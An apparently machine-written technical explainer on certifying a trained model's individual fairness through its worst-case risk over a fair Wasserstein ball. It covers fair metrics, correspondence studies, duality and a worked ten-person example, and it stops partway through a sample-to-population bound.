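# Certifying the individual fairness of a trained model by its worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball

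## Individual fairness and what it means to certify a finished model

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs to people who are similar for the task at hand. It applies to software that scores or sorts people, such as a bank's model for loan applications or an employer's for résumés. The main alternative is group fairness, which compares statistics across groups, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan. A certificate of individual fairness is a provable upper bound, which an auditor computes after training, on how far the model departs from individual fairness.

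Individual fairness grew out of dissatisfaction with group statistics. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones. Interview rates then match across groups, but a strong minority candidate who loses her place to a weaker one is still treated unfairly, and the firm can use the poor performance of those it did interview as an excuse to hire none of them.

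### The definition

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a rule about pairs of people. In the form that later work on certificates uses, a model $h$ is individually fair if

$$d_y(h(x_1),h(x_2)) \le L\,d_x(x_1,x_2)\quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2.$$

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a probability of approval. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent two applicants, each as a list of numbers such as income, debt and years of credit history, and $h(x_1)$ is the first applicant's probability of approval. The output distance $d_y$ is the difference between the two probabilities. The input distance $d_x$, known as the fair metric, is small when the two applicants should get the same treatment. The constant $L$ is the largest allowed ratio of the output distance to the input distance. With $L=1$, the approval probabilities of applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage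 points, while those of applicants at a distance of 1 may differ by any amount.

The 2011 definition has no $L$, because whoever sets the metric can build the scale into it. Under this definition, a model outputs probabilities of outcomes. This randomness matters because a model that outputs only yes or no would give opposite answers to two almost identical applicants on either side of its cutoff.

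A model can be fair in this sense without being good. A lender that gives every applicant the same chance of a loan satisfies the rule perfectly, so Dwork and colleagues look for the fair model that minimizes the lender's losses. The rule also puts little limit on how differently a model may treat people who are far apart under the metric $d_x$, so most of the definition's moral content lies in the choice of that metric.

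### Where the fair metric comes from

Two people at a small distance may still differ in sex or race, and usually the comparison is meant for people who do. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) calls such people "comparable" instead of "similar" for this reason.

Deleting the column for sex or race from the data does not do the job, because other columns carry the same information. A neighbourhood can stand in for race, and a spell of part-time work for sex. The usual construction goes further and removes whole directions from the measurement of distance. Think of each applicant as a point in a space with one axis per feature. A sensitive direction is one along which people differ only in a sensitive attribute or its close correlates. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the span of the sensitive directions,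 and $I$ the identity matrix. The fair metric is then

$$d_x(x_1,x_2)^2=(x_1-x_2)^\top (I-P)\,(x_1-x_2),$$

which is the ordinary squared distance minus everything that lies along the sensitive directions.

Take three features: a repayment score, years of part-time work, and sex coded as 0 or 1. Let the sensitive directions be the axes for part-time work and for sex. Applicant A is (7, 0, 0) and applicant B is (7, 6, 1). Their difference, (0, 6, 1), lies wholly in the sensitive directions, so the projection leaves (0, 0, 0) and the distance between A and B is zero. Applicant C, at (5, 0, 0), shares A's sex and work pattern but sits at distance 2 from A because of the repayment score. At a distance of zero the right-hand side of the definition vanishes, and the model must give A and B exactly the same output whatever the value of $L$. (Textbook metrics do not allow two different points at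 distance zero. Dwork and colleagues ask only that the distance be non-negative, symmetric, and zero from a person to herself.)

Someone still has to choose the directions. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, in public and open to revision, and they pointed to credit scores as a metric that lenders already use. Yurochkin and colleagues describe more mechanical routes:

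- An expert can name the sensitive directions outright.
- Where the records include the sensitive attribute for at least some people, an analyst can fit a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the features. The classifier's weights point in the direction that best gives the attribute away, and that direction joins the sensitive ones.
- Where nobody has recorded the attribute, an expert can supply groups whose members count as comparable. Whatever varies within such a group is by assumption irrelevant to the task, and factor analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation, extracts it.

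How the fair metric is obtained affects the results. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a model to rate words as positive or negative, and wanted it to score all personal names alike. An ordinary model had a gap of 7.01 between its average scores for typically white and typically Black names. Training with a metric that an expert built from the test names themselves cut the gap to 0.11, and training with a metric learned from a separate list of New York baby names cut it to 0.30. The learned metric did better on a check unrelated to names, which compared a pair of sentences about Italian and Mexican food. The gap there was 0.23 with the learned metric and 1.11 with the expert's, so an expert's list can be too narrow.

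The main practical obstacle is still obtaining a metric. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, propose asking experts only whether person *i* is more similar to person *j* or to person *k*, which is easier to answer than how far apart two people are. An earlier method based on such questions needed perfect answers, but theirs allows for mistakes, which they model as more likely when the two distances are close. They prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows, if the true metric has the quadratic form above with some unknown matrix in place of $I-P$.

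### The correspondence study and its mathematical form

Social scientists were testing employers for this kind of unfairness before software began sorting applicants. In a correspondence study, they send employers applications that are equivalent except for a sign of race or sex, then compare the replies. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, usually two stronger and two weaker ones per advertisement. They chose names that were distinctively Black or white in birth records and checked in a street survey that people read them that way. They then randomly assigned Black-sounding names to one stronger and one weaker résumé in each set of four.

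Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent. An applicant would need about eight more years of experience to make up the difference. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, they must account for the gap. Ordinary survey data cannot support that inference, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that their study measures callbacks, not jobs or wages, and that some employers may not have noticed the names.

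Researchers now run the same test on software. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 large language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues also note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination.

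Their counts also show how individual fairness differs from a group gap. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,396 pairs, favoring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap of 2.12 points reflects only the difference between those counts, 510 pairs. Under a metric that puts zero distance between two profiles with different names, all 1,396 pairs are violations, and even the model in the panel with the fewest violations had 547.

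The *loss* measures how wrong the model is about one person. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The *population* is everyone the model will be used on, represented as a probability distribution. The *sample* is the finite set of people whose records the auditor holds. The *risk* is the average loss over the population. The auditor wants to know the risk but can compute only the average loss over the sample. If a model mispredicts repayment for 80 of 1,000 past borrowers, the sample average is 0.08, and the risk is probably close to that.

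In *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), the auditor shifts people to comparable inputs, keeps each person's true outcome fixed, and looks for the shifts that raise the average loss the most. If the model is fair, no such shifts raise it by much. If they can raise it from 0.08 to 0.25, the fairness gap is 0.17, which counts as evidence against the model. Bertrand and Mullainathan tried one kind of change, chosen in advance, whereas the optimisation covers every change of inputs, subject to a cap on the average size of the changes as measured by the metric. The populations that the auditor can reach under the cap form a Wasserstein ball.

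Dwork and colleagues' rule compares one person's output with another's, whereas the auditor's problem compares outputs with true outcomes. As Yurochkin and colleagues point out, this makes accuracy part of the notion of fairness.

### One person, every input, or nearby populations

Guarantees of individual fairness also differ in whom they cover. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, distinguish three scopes. A *local* guarantee concerns one person $x$. It limits the difference in output between $x$ and anyone comparable:

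$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le \tau \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d_x(x,x')\le r.$$

A job applicant with such a guarantee knows that no one within distance $r$ of her would have scored more than $\tau$ above or below her, but the guarantee doesn't cover the next applicant. A *global* guarantee applies the same limit to every input the model could accept, whether or not any such person exists. A *distributional* guarantee limits the average, over a population, of the largest difference in output between each person and anyone comparable. This average must stay below $\tau$ in every population within a Wasserstein ball around the observed one. The auditor's problem of Xue and colleagues has the same scope but uses losses instead of differences in output.

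Global guarantees are the strongest, and Wicker and colleagues call them the gold standard. They also take a lot of computation, partly because they cover people who will never apply, such as, in Wicker and colleagues' example, a three-year-old billionaire seeking a small business loan. In the work they review, training a neural network with only 32 hidden units (the computing elements between input and output) to be globally fair could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling can guarantee the rule for all pairs of people, however much computing power is available. Most pairs are never sampled, and any of them may violate the rule.

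The distributional scope is a compromise between the other two. It covers people outside the sample, which a local guarantee does not, and gives little weight to people unlike any real applicant. Yurochkin and colleagues, who proposed it, also favor it because the worst case can be computed efficiently and the result on a sample carries over to the population. Its drawback is that it reveals only aggregate violations. With a loss of 0 or 1, a fairness gap of 0.01 could mean that one person in a hundred has a comparable counterpart about whom the model is wrong, but the gap does not identify that person.

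### Training, searching and certifying

Work on individual fairness mixes three activities, and a claim that a model "is fair" may rest on any of them.

Training for fairness changes the model. Yurochkin and colleagues fit the model to the worst comparable versions of the training data instead of the original data. They tested the result on an income-prediction task by making two copies of each record, one listed as a husband and the other as a wife. An ordinary model classified both copies alike 84.8 per cent of the time, and theirs did so 93.4 per cent of the time. This improvement was measured on test records and proves nothing about other people. Some training methods come with a proof. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a network that is provably fair on the entire input space and keeps it so during training. An employer that has already bought a finished model cannot use such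 methods, because they have to be applied during training.

A search looks for violations in a trained model without changing it. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe this as looking for a witness, such as two comparable people with very different outputs, and verification as proving that no witness exists. Finding a witness proves a violation, but if the search finds none, either the model is fair or the search missed one.

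Certifying a model puts an upper bound on its fairness violation, while searching for violations gives only a lower bound. Suppose a search finds shifts within the budget that raise the average loss by 0.17, and a separate calculation proves that no such shifts can raise it by more than 0.22. The true gap is then between 0.17 and 0.22. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 0.25 can pass the model, and one who tolerates 0.10 can reject it. An auditor who tolerates 0.20 needs a better search or a tighter proof to decide.

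Dwork and colleagues designed their framework for building fair classifiers, but noticed in 2011 that it could also certify existing ones. They added that an auditor can do this even when the definition of fairness depends on data the classifier never receives. For example, a bank's model may have no access to applicants' race, while the auditor who builds the metric does.

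## The worst-case risk over comparable populations

### The cost of moving people

An auditor starts with $N$ records. Record $i$ pairs a person's features $x_i$ with her true outcome $y_i$, such as whether she repaid a loan. Yurochkin and colleagues put a cost on turning one record into another:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases} d_x(x,x')^2 & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\ne y'.\end{cases}$$

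A change of features costs the squared fair metric. A change of outcome costs infinitely much, so it never fits within a finite budget. Without this ban, the auditor could turn people who repaid into people who defaulted, and the model's loss would rise even if it treated all comparable people alike. (The formula for the squared metric in Yurochkin and colleagues' paper has a stray square root, but their later calculations use the squared distance, as here.)

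To compare whole populations, the auditor needs a transport plan. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the idea with dirt. One population is a pile of dirt, the other is a pile of a different shape, and a plan lists how much dirt goes from each spot in the first pile to each spot in the second. The fair Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

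$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\Pi\in\mathcal C(P,Q)}\ \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\Pi}\,[\,c(z,z')\,].$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are records, and $\mathcal C(P,Q)$ is the set of plans that start from exactly the population $P$ and end with exactly the population $Q$.

Suppose one population has two applicants with repayment scores of 5 and 7, another has two with scores of 6 and 8, and all four repaid. Sending 5 to 6 and 7 to 8 gives an average squared difference of 1. Sending 5 to 8 and 7 to 6 gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The first plan has the smallest average, so the distance is 1. If one of the four had defaulted, the distance would be infinite, because no plan could pair every applicant with one who had the same outcome.

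Many texts, including that of Kuhn and colleagues, take a root at the end so that the Wasserstein distance is in the same units as the underlying metric. The fair Wasserstein distance has no such root, so a budget of 0.02 limits the average *squared* distance, which corresponds to a typical move of about 0.14.

### The ball and the worst case inside it

Let $P_N$ be the population that gives each of the $N$ records a weight of $1/N$. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all populations $P$ with $W(P,P_N)\le\varepsilon$, that is, everything the auditor can make from the data at an average cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The worst-case risk is the largest average loss in the ball:

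$$R(\varepsilon)=\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(h(x),y)\,],$$

where $\ell(h(x),y)$ is the loss when the model $h$ judges a person with features $x$ and outcome $y$. The fairness gap is $R(\varepsilon)$ minus the average loss on the data. The formula has a supremum instead of a maximum because a single worst population need not exist, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. Sometimes there is only a sequence of populations whose losses approach the limit.

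A neighbourhood of the data is also often defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each value occurs in two distributions. This suits an auditor badly because the resulting ball contains only people who are already in the data, and so leaves out the unsampled counterparts who matter most for fairness. The divergence also doesn't depend on how close two values are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate this with the grey levels of a photograph. They measure how far a copy with reduced contrast is from the original and from a version too dark to make out. The divergence is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, which wrongly places the copy closer to the dark version. The ordinary Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, respectively.

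Most work on Wasserstein balls uses the radius to allow for sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, for instance, make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence. In a fairness audit, the radius instead limits how far the sample may be moved, and the ball usually does not contain the true population. If 612 of 1,000 sampled borrowers repaid and the population rate is 61.3 per cent, the distance between sample and population is infinite because outcomes cannot be changed. Extending $R(\varepsilon)$ from the sample to the population therefore requires a separate argument.

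### Two definitions of distributionally robust fairness

Yurochkin and colleagues call a model $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-distributionally robustly fair if its worst-case risk is at most the tolerance:

$$R(\varepsilon)\le\delta.$$

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, use the same name, and credit the same source, for a different condition, which limits the fairness gap:

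$$R(\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_{P_N}[\ell(h(x),y)]\le\delta.$$

Testing the worst-case risk and testing the gap can give different results for the same model. If the tolerance is 0.10 and a model is wrong about 30 per cent of people, whatever comparable inputs the auditor substitutes, its worst-case risk is 0.30 and its gap is zero. The model therefore fails the test on worst-case risk but passes the test on the gap.

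Since losses are never negative, the gap is never larger than the worst-case risk, so a model that passes the first test also passes the second at the same tolerance. A model that passes the second test at $\delta$ passes the first at $\delta$ plus its ordinary average loss. The first definition tests accuracy and fairness together, while the second isolates the effect of moving people. Yurochkin and colleagues switch to the gap when they state what their training method guarantees. A certificate that gives only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is ambiguous, so the auditor should also state whether $\delta$ limits the worst-case risk or the gap.

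### The dual form

The definition of $R(\varepsilon)$ involves a search over infinitely many populations. The dual form replaces it with a search over a single number, the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)\Big\},\qquad \phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)=\sup_{x}\big\{\ell(h(x),y_i)-\lambda\,d_x(x,x_i)^2\big\}.$$

The auditor replaces the cap on total transport cost with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. For each person, the inner maximisation finds the input with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for moving there. Keeping the original input incurs no penalty, so $\phi_\lambda$ is never below the person's actual loss. Raising $\lambda$ discourages moves, which lowers the second term but raises the first, $\lambda\varepsilon$.

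**Every multiplier gives an upper bound.** In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) give a short proof of this half of the result for general transport costs.

1. Fix any $\lambda\ge0$, any population $P$ in the ball, and any small number $\eta>0$. By the definition of $W$, some plan turns $P_N$ into $P$ at an average cost of at most $\varepsilon+\eta$. Since this cost is finite, the plan changes nobody's outcome.
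2. Suppose the plan sends some of person $i$'s weight to the input $x$. The number $\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)$ is the highest value of loss minus price over all inputs, so it is at least the value at this particular $x$. Rearranging gives
$$\ell(h(x),y_i)\le\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,d_x(x,x_i)^2.$$
3. Average both sides over the plan. The left side becomes the average loss in $P$, because the plan ends in $P$. The first term on the right becomes the average of $\phi_\lambda$ over the records, because the plan starts from $P_N$. The last term is $\lambda$ times the average cost, which is at most $\lambda(\varepsilon+\eta)$. Hence
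$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(h(x),y)]\le\lambda(\varepsilon+\eta)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i).$$
4. This holds for every $\eta>0$, so it also holds with $\eta=0$. It holds for every $P$ in the ball, so the right side is an upper bound on $R(\varepsilon)$.

The auditor therefore does not have to find the best multiplier, because a poor choice still gives a sound bound, only a looser one. However, the proof requires each $\phi_\lambda$ to be the true supremum or something larger. A search that stops too early returns a number that is too small, which invalidates step 2. This is a serious practical difficulty because the inner maximisation is often hard.

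**The bound is exact at the best multiplier.** This half of the duality result is called strong duality. Without it, every $\lambda$ might give a bound above the true worst-case risk, and an auditor could reject a fair model because the bound was loose. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove strong duality in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* by treating $R$ as a function of the budget.

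The curve never falls, since every population that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. It is also concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more loss than the one before. To see why, take one population that fits a budget of $\varepsilon_1$ and another that fits $\varepsilon_2$. An equal mixture of them fits the average of the two budgets, and its loss is the average of the two losses.

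A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie above it. Among the lines with slope $\lambda$, the lowest one that stays above $R$ has a vertical intercept equal to the largest value of $R(\varepsilon')-\lambda\varepsilon'$ over all budgets $\varepsilon'$. This intercept is the largest possible value of the average loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost, with no cap on that cost. Without a cap, moving one person's input leaves no less budget for the others, so the auditor can choose the worst input for each person separately. The intercept is therefore the average of $\phi_\lambda$, and the line's value at $\varepsilon$ is the expression inside the minimum above. The lowest of these lines at $\varepsilon$ touches the curve there, which gives the equality.

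The theorems differ in what they assume:

- Blanchet and Murthy need a loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps (upper semicontinuity), and a cost that is zero only between identical points.
- Gao and Kleywegt need a similar loss, and a cost that is a power of a true metric.
- Zhang and colleagues allow any measurable loss and any measurable cost that is zero from a point to itself, including infinite costs. They add one condition, that choosing inputs person by person and then averaging gives the same result as choosing the best plan overall. The condition holds for a finite sample and for the usual spaces of numerical features.

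Yurochkin et al. and Maity et al. both cite Blanchet and Murthy for the dual. But a fair metric built from sensitive directions sets the distance between some different people to zero, which Blanchet and Murthy's assumptions exclude. The theorem of Zhang et al. covers both this case and the ban on changing outcomes, for every budget above zero.

### The unfair map

The inner maximisation yields an input as well as a number. Yurochkin and colleagues define the unfair map as the function that sends each person to that input:

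$$T_\lambda(x_i)\in\arg\max_x\big\{\ell(h(x),y_i)-\lambda\,d_x(x,x_i)^2\big\}.$$

The unfair map shows where the model treats comparable people differently, and it can lead to inputs that resemble nobody in the data. Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate it with a large group of points on the left and a small group on the right, where the horizontal direction is the sensitive one. An ordinary classifier fits the large group and performs poorly on the small one. The unfair map moves members of the small group left towards the large group, with hardly any vertical movement, and the loss rises considerably.

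The auditor also uses the map to adjust the multiplier, raising it if the average transport cost of the map's moves exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowering it if the cost is less. Yurochkin and colleagues' algorithm repeats this on small batches of records until the multiplier settles. Blanchet and Murthy show that, at the optimal multiplier, a worst-case plan moves people only to inputs that solve their inner maximisation. If that multiplier is above zero, the plan's average transport cost equals $\varepsilon$.

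Maity and colleagues use "unfair map" slightly differently, to mean the point that a gradient-based search reaches after a fixed time. That point may fall short of the maximum.

### Ten people, two routes

Suppose an auditor has records of ten people and uses a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The model is wrong about two of them, so the average loss is 0.20. For the other eight, the squared distance to the nearest misclassified counterpart with the same true outcome is 0.1 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben, 0.4 for Cleo and at least 10 for each of the remaining five. The budget is $\varepsilon=0.02$.

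The auditor can find the worst-case risk directly by building the worst population. Each person has a weight of 0.1, so moving Ana uses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the budget and raises the error by 0.10. Moving Ben would use 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but only 0.01 is left, so the auditor can move only half of Ben's weight. This uses the rest of the budget and raises the error by another 0.05, to 0.35. The two people whom the model already gets wrong stay where they are, since their loss cannot rise any further.

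This plan proves that the worst-case risk is at least 0.35. To show that no other plan does better, the auditor turns to the dual. At a price of $\lambda$:

- Each of the two misclassified people contributes 1.
- Ana contributes $1-0.1\lambda$, or 0 if that is negative, because she can always stay put.
- Ben contributes $1-0.2\lambda$ and Cleo $1-0.4\lambda$, with the same floor at 0.
- The other five contribute nothing at any price of 0.1 or more.

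The table shows the resulting bound for several prices.

| $\lambda$ | $\lambda\varepsilon$ | Average of $\phi_\lambda$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda=5$, Ana contributes 0.5 while Ben and Cleo contribute nothing. The average is (2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.25, and adding $5\times0.02$ gives a bound of 0.35. The plan attains this bound, so the worst-case risk is exactly 0.35 and the fairness gap is 0.15. Weak duality is enough for this check, because a plan and a multiplier that give the same value must both be optimal.

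An auditor who tolerates a worst-case risk of up to 0.38 could have stopped at $\lambda=4$, where the bound of 0.36 is low enough to pass the model.

### Why the worst case may split a person

At $\lambda=5$ Ben's inner maximisation is a tie, because moving him raises his loss from 0 to 1 but adds a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1. The unfair map may therefore leave him in place or move him, but neither choice reproduces the worst case. If he stays, the plan's transport cost is 0.01 and the error is 0.30. If he moves, the error is 0.40, but the transport cost is 0.03, which exceeds the budget of 0.02. Only a mixture of the two plans can use exactly the whole budget.

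Blanchet and Murthy give the general rule for a loss of 0 or 1. The auditor moves everyone whose transport cost is below $1/\lambda$, leaves everyone above that threshold, and moves a fraction of those exactly at it. Here the threshold is 1/5 = 0.2, which is Ben's squared distance. The fraction to move is the budget left after the shorter moves divided by the budget a full move would use, which is (0.02 − 0.01)/0.02, or one half.

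Splitting a person makes sense because each record stands for a share of a population. If Ben represents 1,000 people out of 10,000, the plan moves 500 of them. If each person had to move whole, the budget would allow moving either Ana or Ben but not both, and the worst-case risk would be only 0.30. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.32 would then pass a model that should fail. The whole-person problem also has no exact dual of this kind. Its worst-case risk jumps as the budget grows, so it is not a concave function of the budget, and the proof of strong duality relied on mixing populations, which is impossible when people must move whole.

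Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case population exists, there is one with at most $N+1$ points, in which at most one person's weight is split between two inputs. In the example, the worst case has eleven points, one for each of nine people and two for Ben. The example therefore shows that Yurochkin and colleagues' description of the worst case is not always right, because they describe a population of $N$ points in which the unfair map moves each person's whole weight to a single input.

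Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, give a short proof by counting constraints. The plan must account for the full weight of each of the $N$ people, which gives $N$ equations, and stay within the budget, which adds one more constraint. The average loss is linear in the plan's weights, and a linear problem with $N+1$ constraints that has a solution also has one with at most $N+1$ non-zero weights. Yue and colleagues state the theorem for a true metric, but the counting does not require one, so the proof also works for a fair metric whenever a worst-case population exists.

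Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace how successive proofs reduced the number of points needed from $N+3$ to $N+2$ and then to $N+1$, which is the lowest possible in general. $N$ points are enough when the loss is concave in the features and the set of possible inputs is convex and bounded. The auditor can then replace the two inputs a person is split between with their weighted average, without raising the transport cost or lowering the loss. The 0-1 loss is not concave, and neither are the losses of most models in use.

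The gap is small in a large sample. Only one person has to split, so with losses between 0 and 1 the whole-person answer falls short by at most $1/N$, which is 0.1 with ten records and 0.001 with a thousand. Gao and Kleywegt also show that an auditor can close the gap by making $K$ copies of each record, each with a $K$th of the weight, and moving each copy whole. Two copies of each person are enough in the example, since one copy of Ben moves and the other stays.

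### How the answer changes with the budget

In the example, the worst-case risk is 0.20 with no budget and rises to 0.30 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, when Ana has moved completely. It reaches 0.40 at $\varepsilon=0.03$, when Ben has too, and 0.50 at $\varepsilon=0.07$, when Cleo has. After that the curve is almost flat, because moving any of the other five has a transport cost of at least 1. The three segments have slopes of 10, 5 and 2.5. These slopes are the optimal values of $\lambda$ for budgets within each segment, so the optimal $\lambda$ also measures how sensitive the worst-case risk is to the budget. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, where $\lambda=5$, an extra 0.001 of budget raises the worst-case risk by 0.005.

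A certificate for one budget covers every smaller budget, because the fairness gap never falls as the budget grows. It also bounds the gap at larger budgets. Since the curve is concave, doubling the budget can at most double the gap. In the example, the gap is 0.15 at a budget of 0.02, so it cannot exceed 0.30 at 0.04, where its actual value is 0.225.

The budget limits an average, so some people can move far even when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the example, Ana can move a squared distance of 0.1, five times the budget, because eight other people do not move. Zhang and colleagues also consider a cap that applies to each person separately. Under suitable conditions, the worst case is then the average, over people, of the highest loss each can reach within the cap. With a cap of 0.02, nobody in the example can reach a misclassified counterpart, and the error stays at 0.20. With a cap of 0.2,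 Ana and Ben both move completely, and the error rises to 0.40. An auditor who wants to say that no individual moves further than a given distance needs the per-person cap.

#### A link to the pairwise rule

The dependence on $\varepsilon$ also shows how the certificate relates to the rule of Dwork and colleagues, which limits the difference in output between any two people to $L$ times their distance. Suppose the model gives a probability of repayment and the loss is the absolute difference between that probability and the outcome, 0 or 1. The loss then changes no faster than the output. Moving people according to any plan raises the average loss by at most $L$ times the average distance moved, and the average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. For every plan within the budget, therefore,

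$$R(\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_{P_N}[\ell(h(x),y)]\le L\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With $L=1$ and a budget of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.142, so a model that satisfies the pairwise rule gets a certificate without any search. A certificate does not imply that the model satisfies the pairwise rule, because the gap is an average.

#### Distance zero

With a true metric, a ball of radius zero contains only the empirical distribution of the data, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note, so the worst-case risk at $\varepsilon=0$ is the ordinary average loss. But a fair metric assigns zero distance to changes along the sensitive directions, so the ball of radius zero also contains every population that the auditor can make by changing people only in those directions, and the worst-case risk can exceed the average loss.

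Suppose one of the five remaining people in the example, Dev, has a misclassified counterpart at distance zero, perhaps someone who differs from him only in sex and years of part-time work. The auditor can move Dev there without using any of the budget, so the worst-case risk at $\varepsilon=0$ is 0.30. The whole curve shifts up by 0.10, and the worst-case risk at $\varepsilon=0.02$ becomes 0.45. In the dual, Dev contributes 1 for every $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ times zero is zero. The gap between the worst-case risk at $\varepsilon=0$ and the ordinary error is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if only their sensitive features changed. It is the closest mathematical equivalent of a correspondence study that changes only the name on a résumé.

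Moves that use none of the budget can also make the worst-case risk infinite. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the loss grows without limit as the model becomes confidently wrong. If the model gives any weight to a sensitive direction and inputs can be arbitrarily large, the auditor can move a person along that direction until the loss exceeds any given number, however small the budget. Restricting the search to plausible inputs prevents this. Yurochkin and colleagues assume a bounded input space in their theory.

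The dual formula can overstate the worst-case risk at exactly $\varepsilon=0$, because the risk can jump there. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the loss is 0 at one point and 1 everywhere else, all the data are at that point, and the cost is ordinary distance. The true risk is 0 at a budget of zero, because nothing can move, but 1 at any positive budget, because the auditor can move all the data slightly. The dual formula gives 1 even at zero. The same jump can occur when an applicant is exactly on a classifier's cutoff. The risk does not jump if the extra loss from a move is at most some continuous, concave function of its cost that starts at zero, such as the $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ above.

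## From the audited sample to the population

The worst-case risk $R(\varepsilon)$ describes the $N$ people whose records the auditor holds, but a bank or an employer will use the model on other people. The auditor therefore wants the population version, $R_*(\varepsilon)$, which is the largest average loss over all distributions within a fair Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$ from the population distribution $P_*$. The population's fairness gap is $R_*(\varepsilon)$ minus the average loss on $P_*$. Yurochkin and colleagues proved that the sample's gap approaches the population's as $N$ grows, so they called the sample's gap a certificate of individual fairness.

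### The original theorem

Their theorem covers every model in a class at once, for example all neural networks of a given shape. Training picks the model that does best on the records, so the chosen model may look fair on those records by accident. A guarantee for the whole class includes whichever model training picks. The theorem therefore bounds the largest error over the class $\mathcal H$:

$$\Delta_N=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|R_*(\varepsilon)-R(\varepsilon)\big|.$$

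It rests on three assumptions:

1. No two inputs are further apart than some diameter $D$.
2. Losses lie between 0 and $M$. For two people with the same outcome, they differ by at most $L_\ell\,d_x(x_1,x_2)$, where $L_\ell$ is a constant for the whole class.
3. The auditor's transport cost may be wrong, but for any two people with the same outcome it is within $\kappa D^2$ of the true cost.

The constant for the loss, $L_\ell$, is different from the $L$ in Dwork and colleagues' pairwise rule. That $L$ limits differences in output and is small for a fair model. Yurochkin and colleagues stress that $L_\ell$ "may be much larger", so a model can satisfy the second assumption without being fair in any useful sense.

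Under Proposition 3.1 of their paper, with probability at least $1-t$ over the draw of the sample,

$$\Delta_N\le \frac{48\,\mathfrak C}{\sqrt N}+\frac{48\,L_\ell D^2}{\sqrt{N\varepsilon}}+\frac{L_\ell\,\kappa D^2}{\sqrt\varepsilon}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/t)}{2N}}.$$

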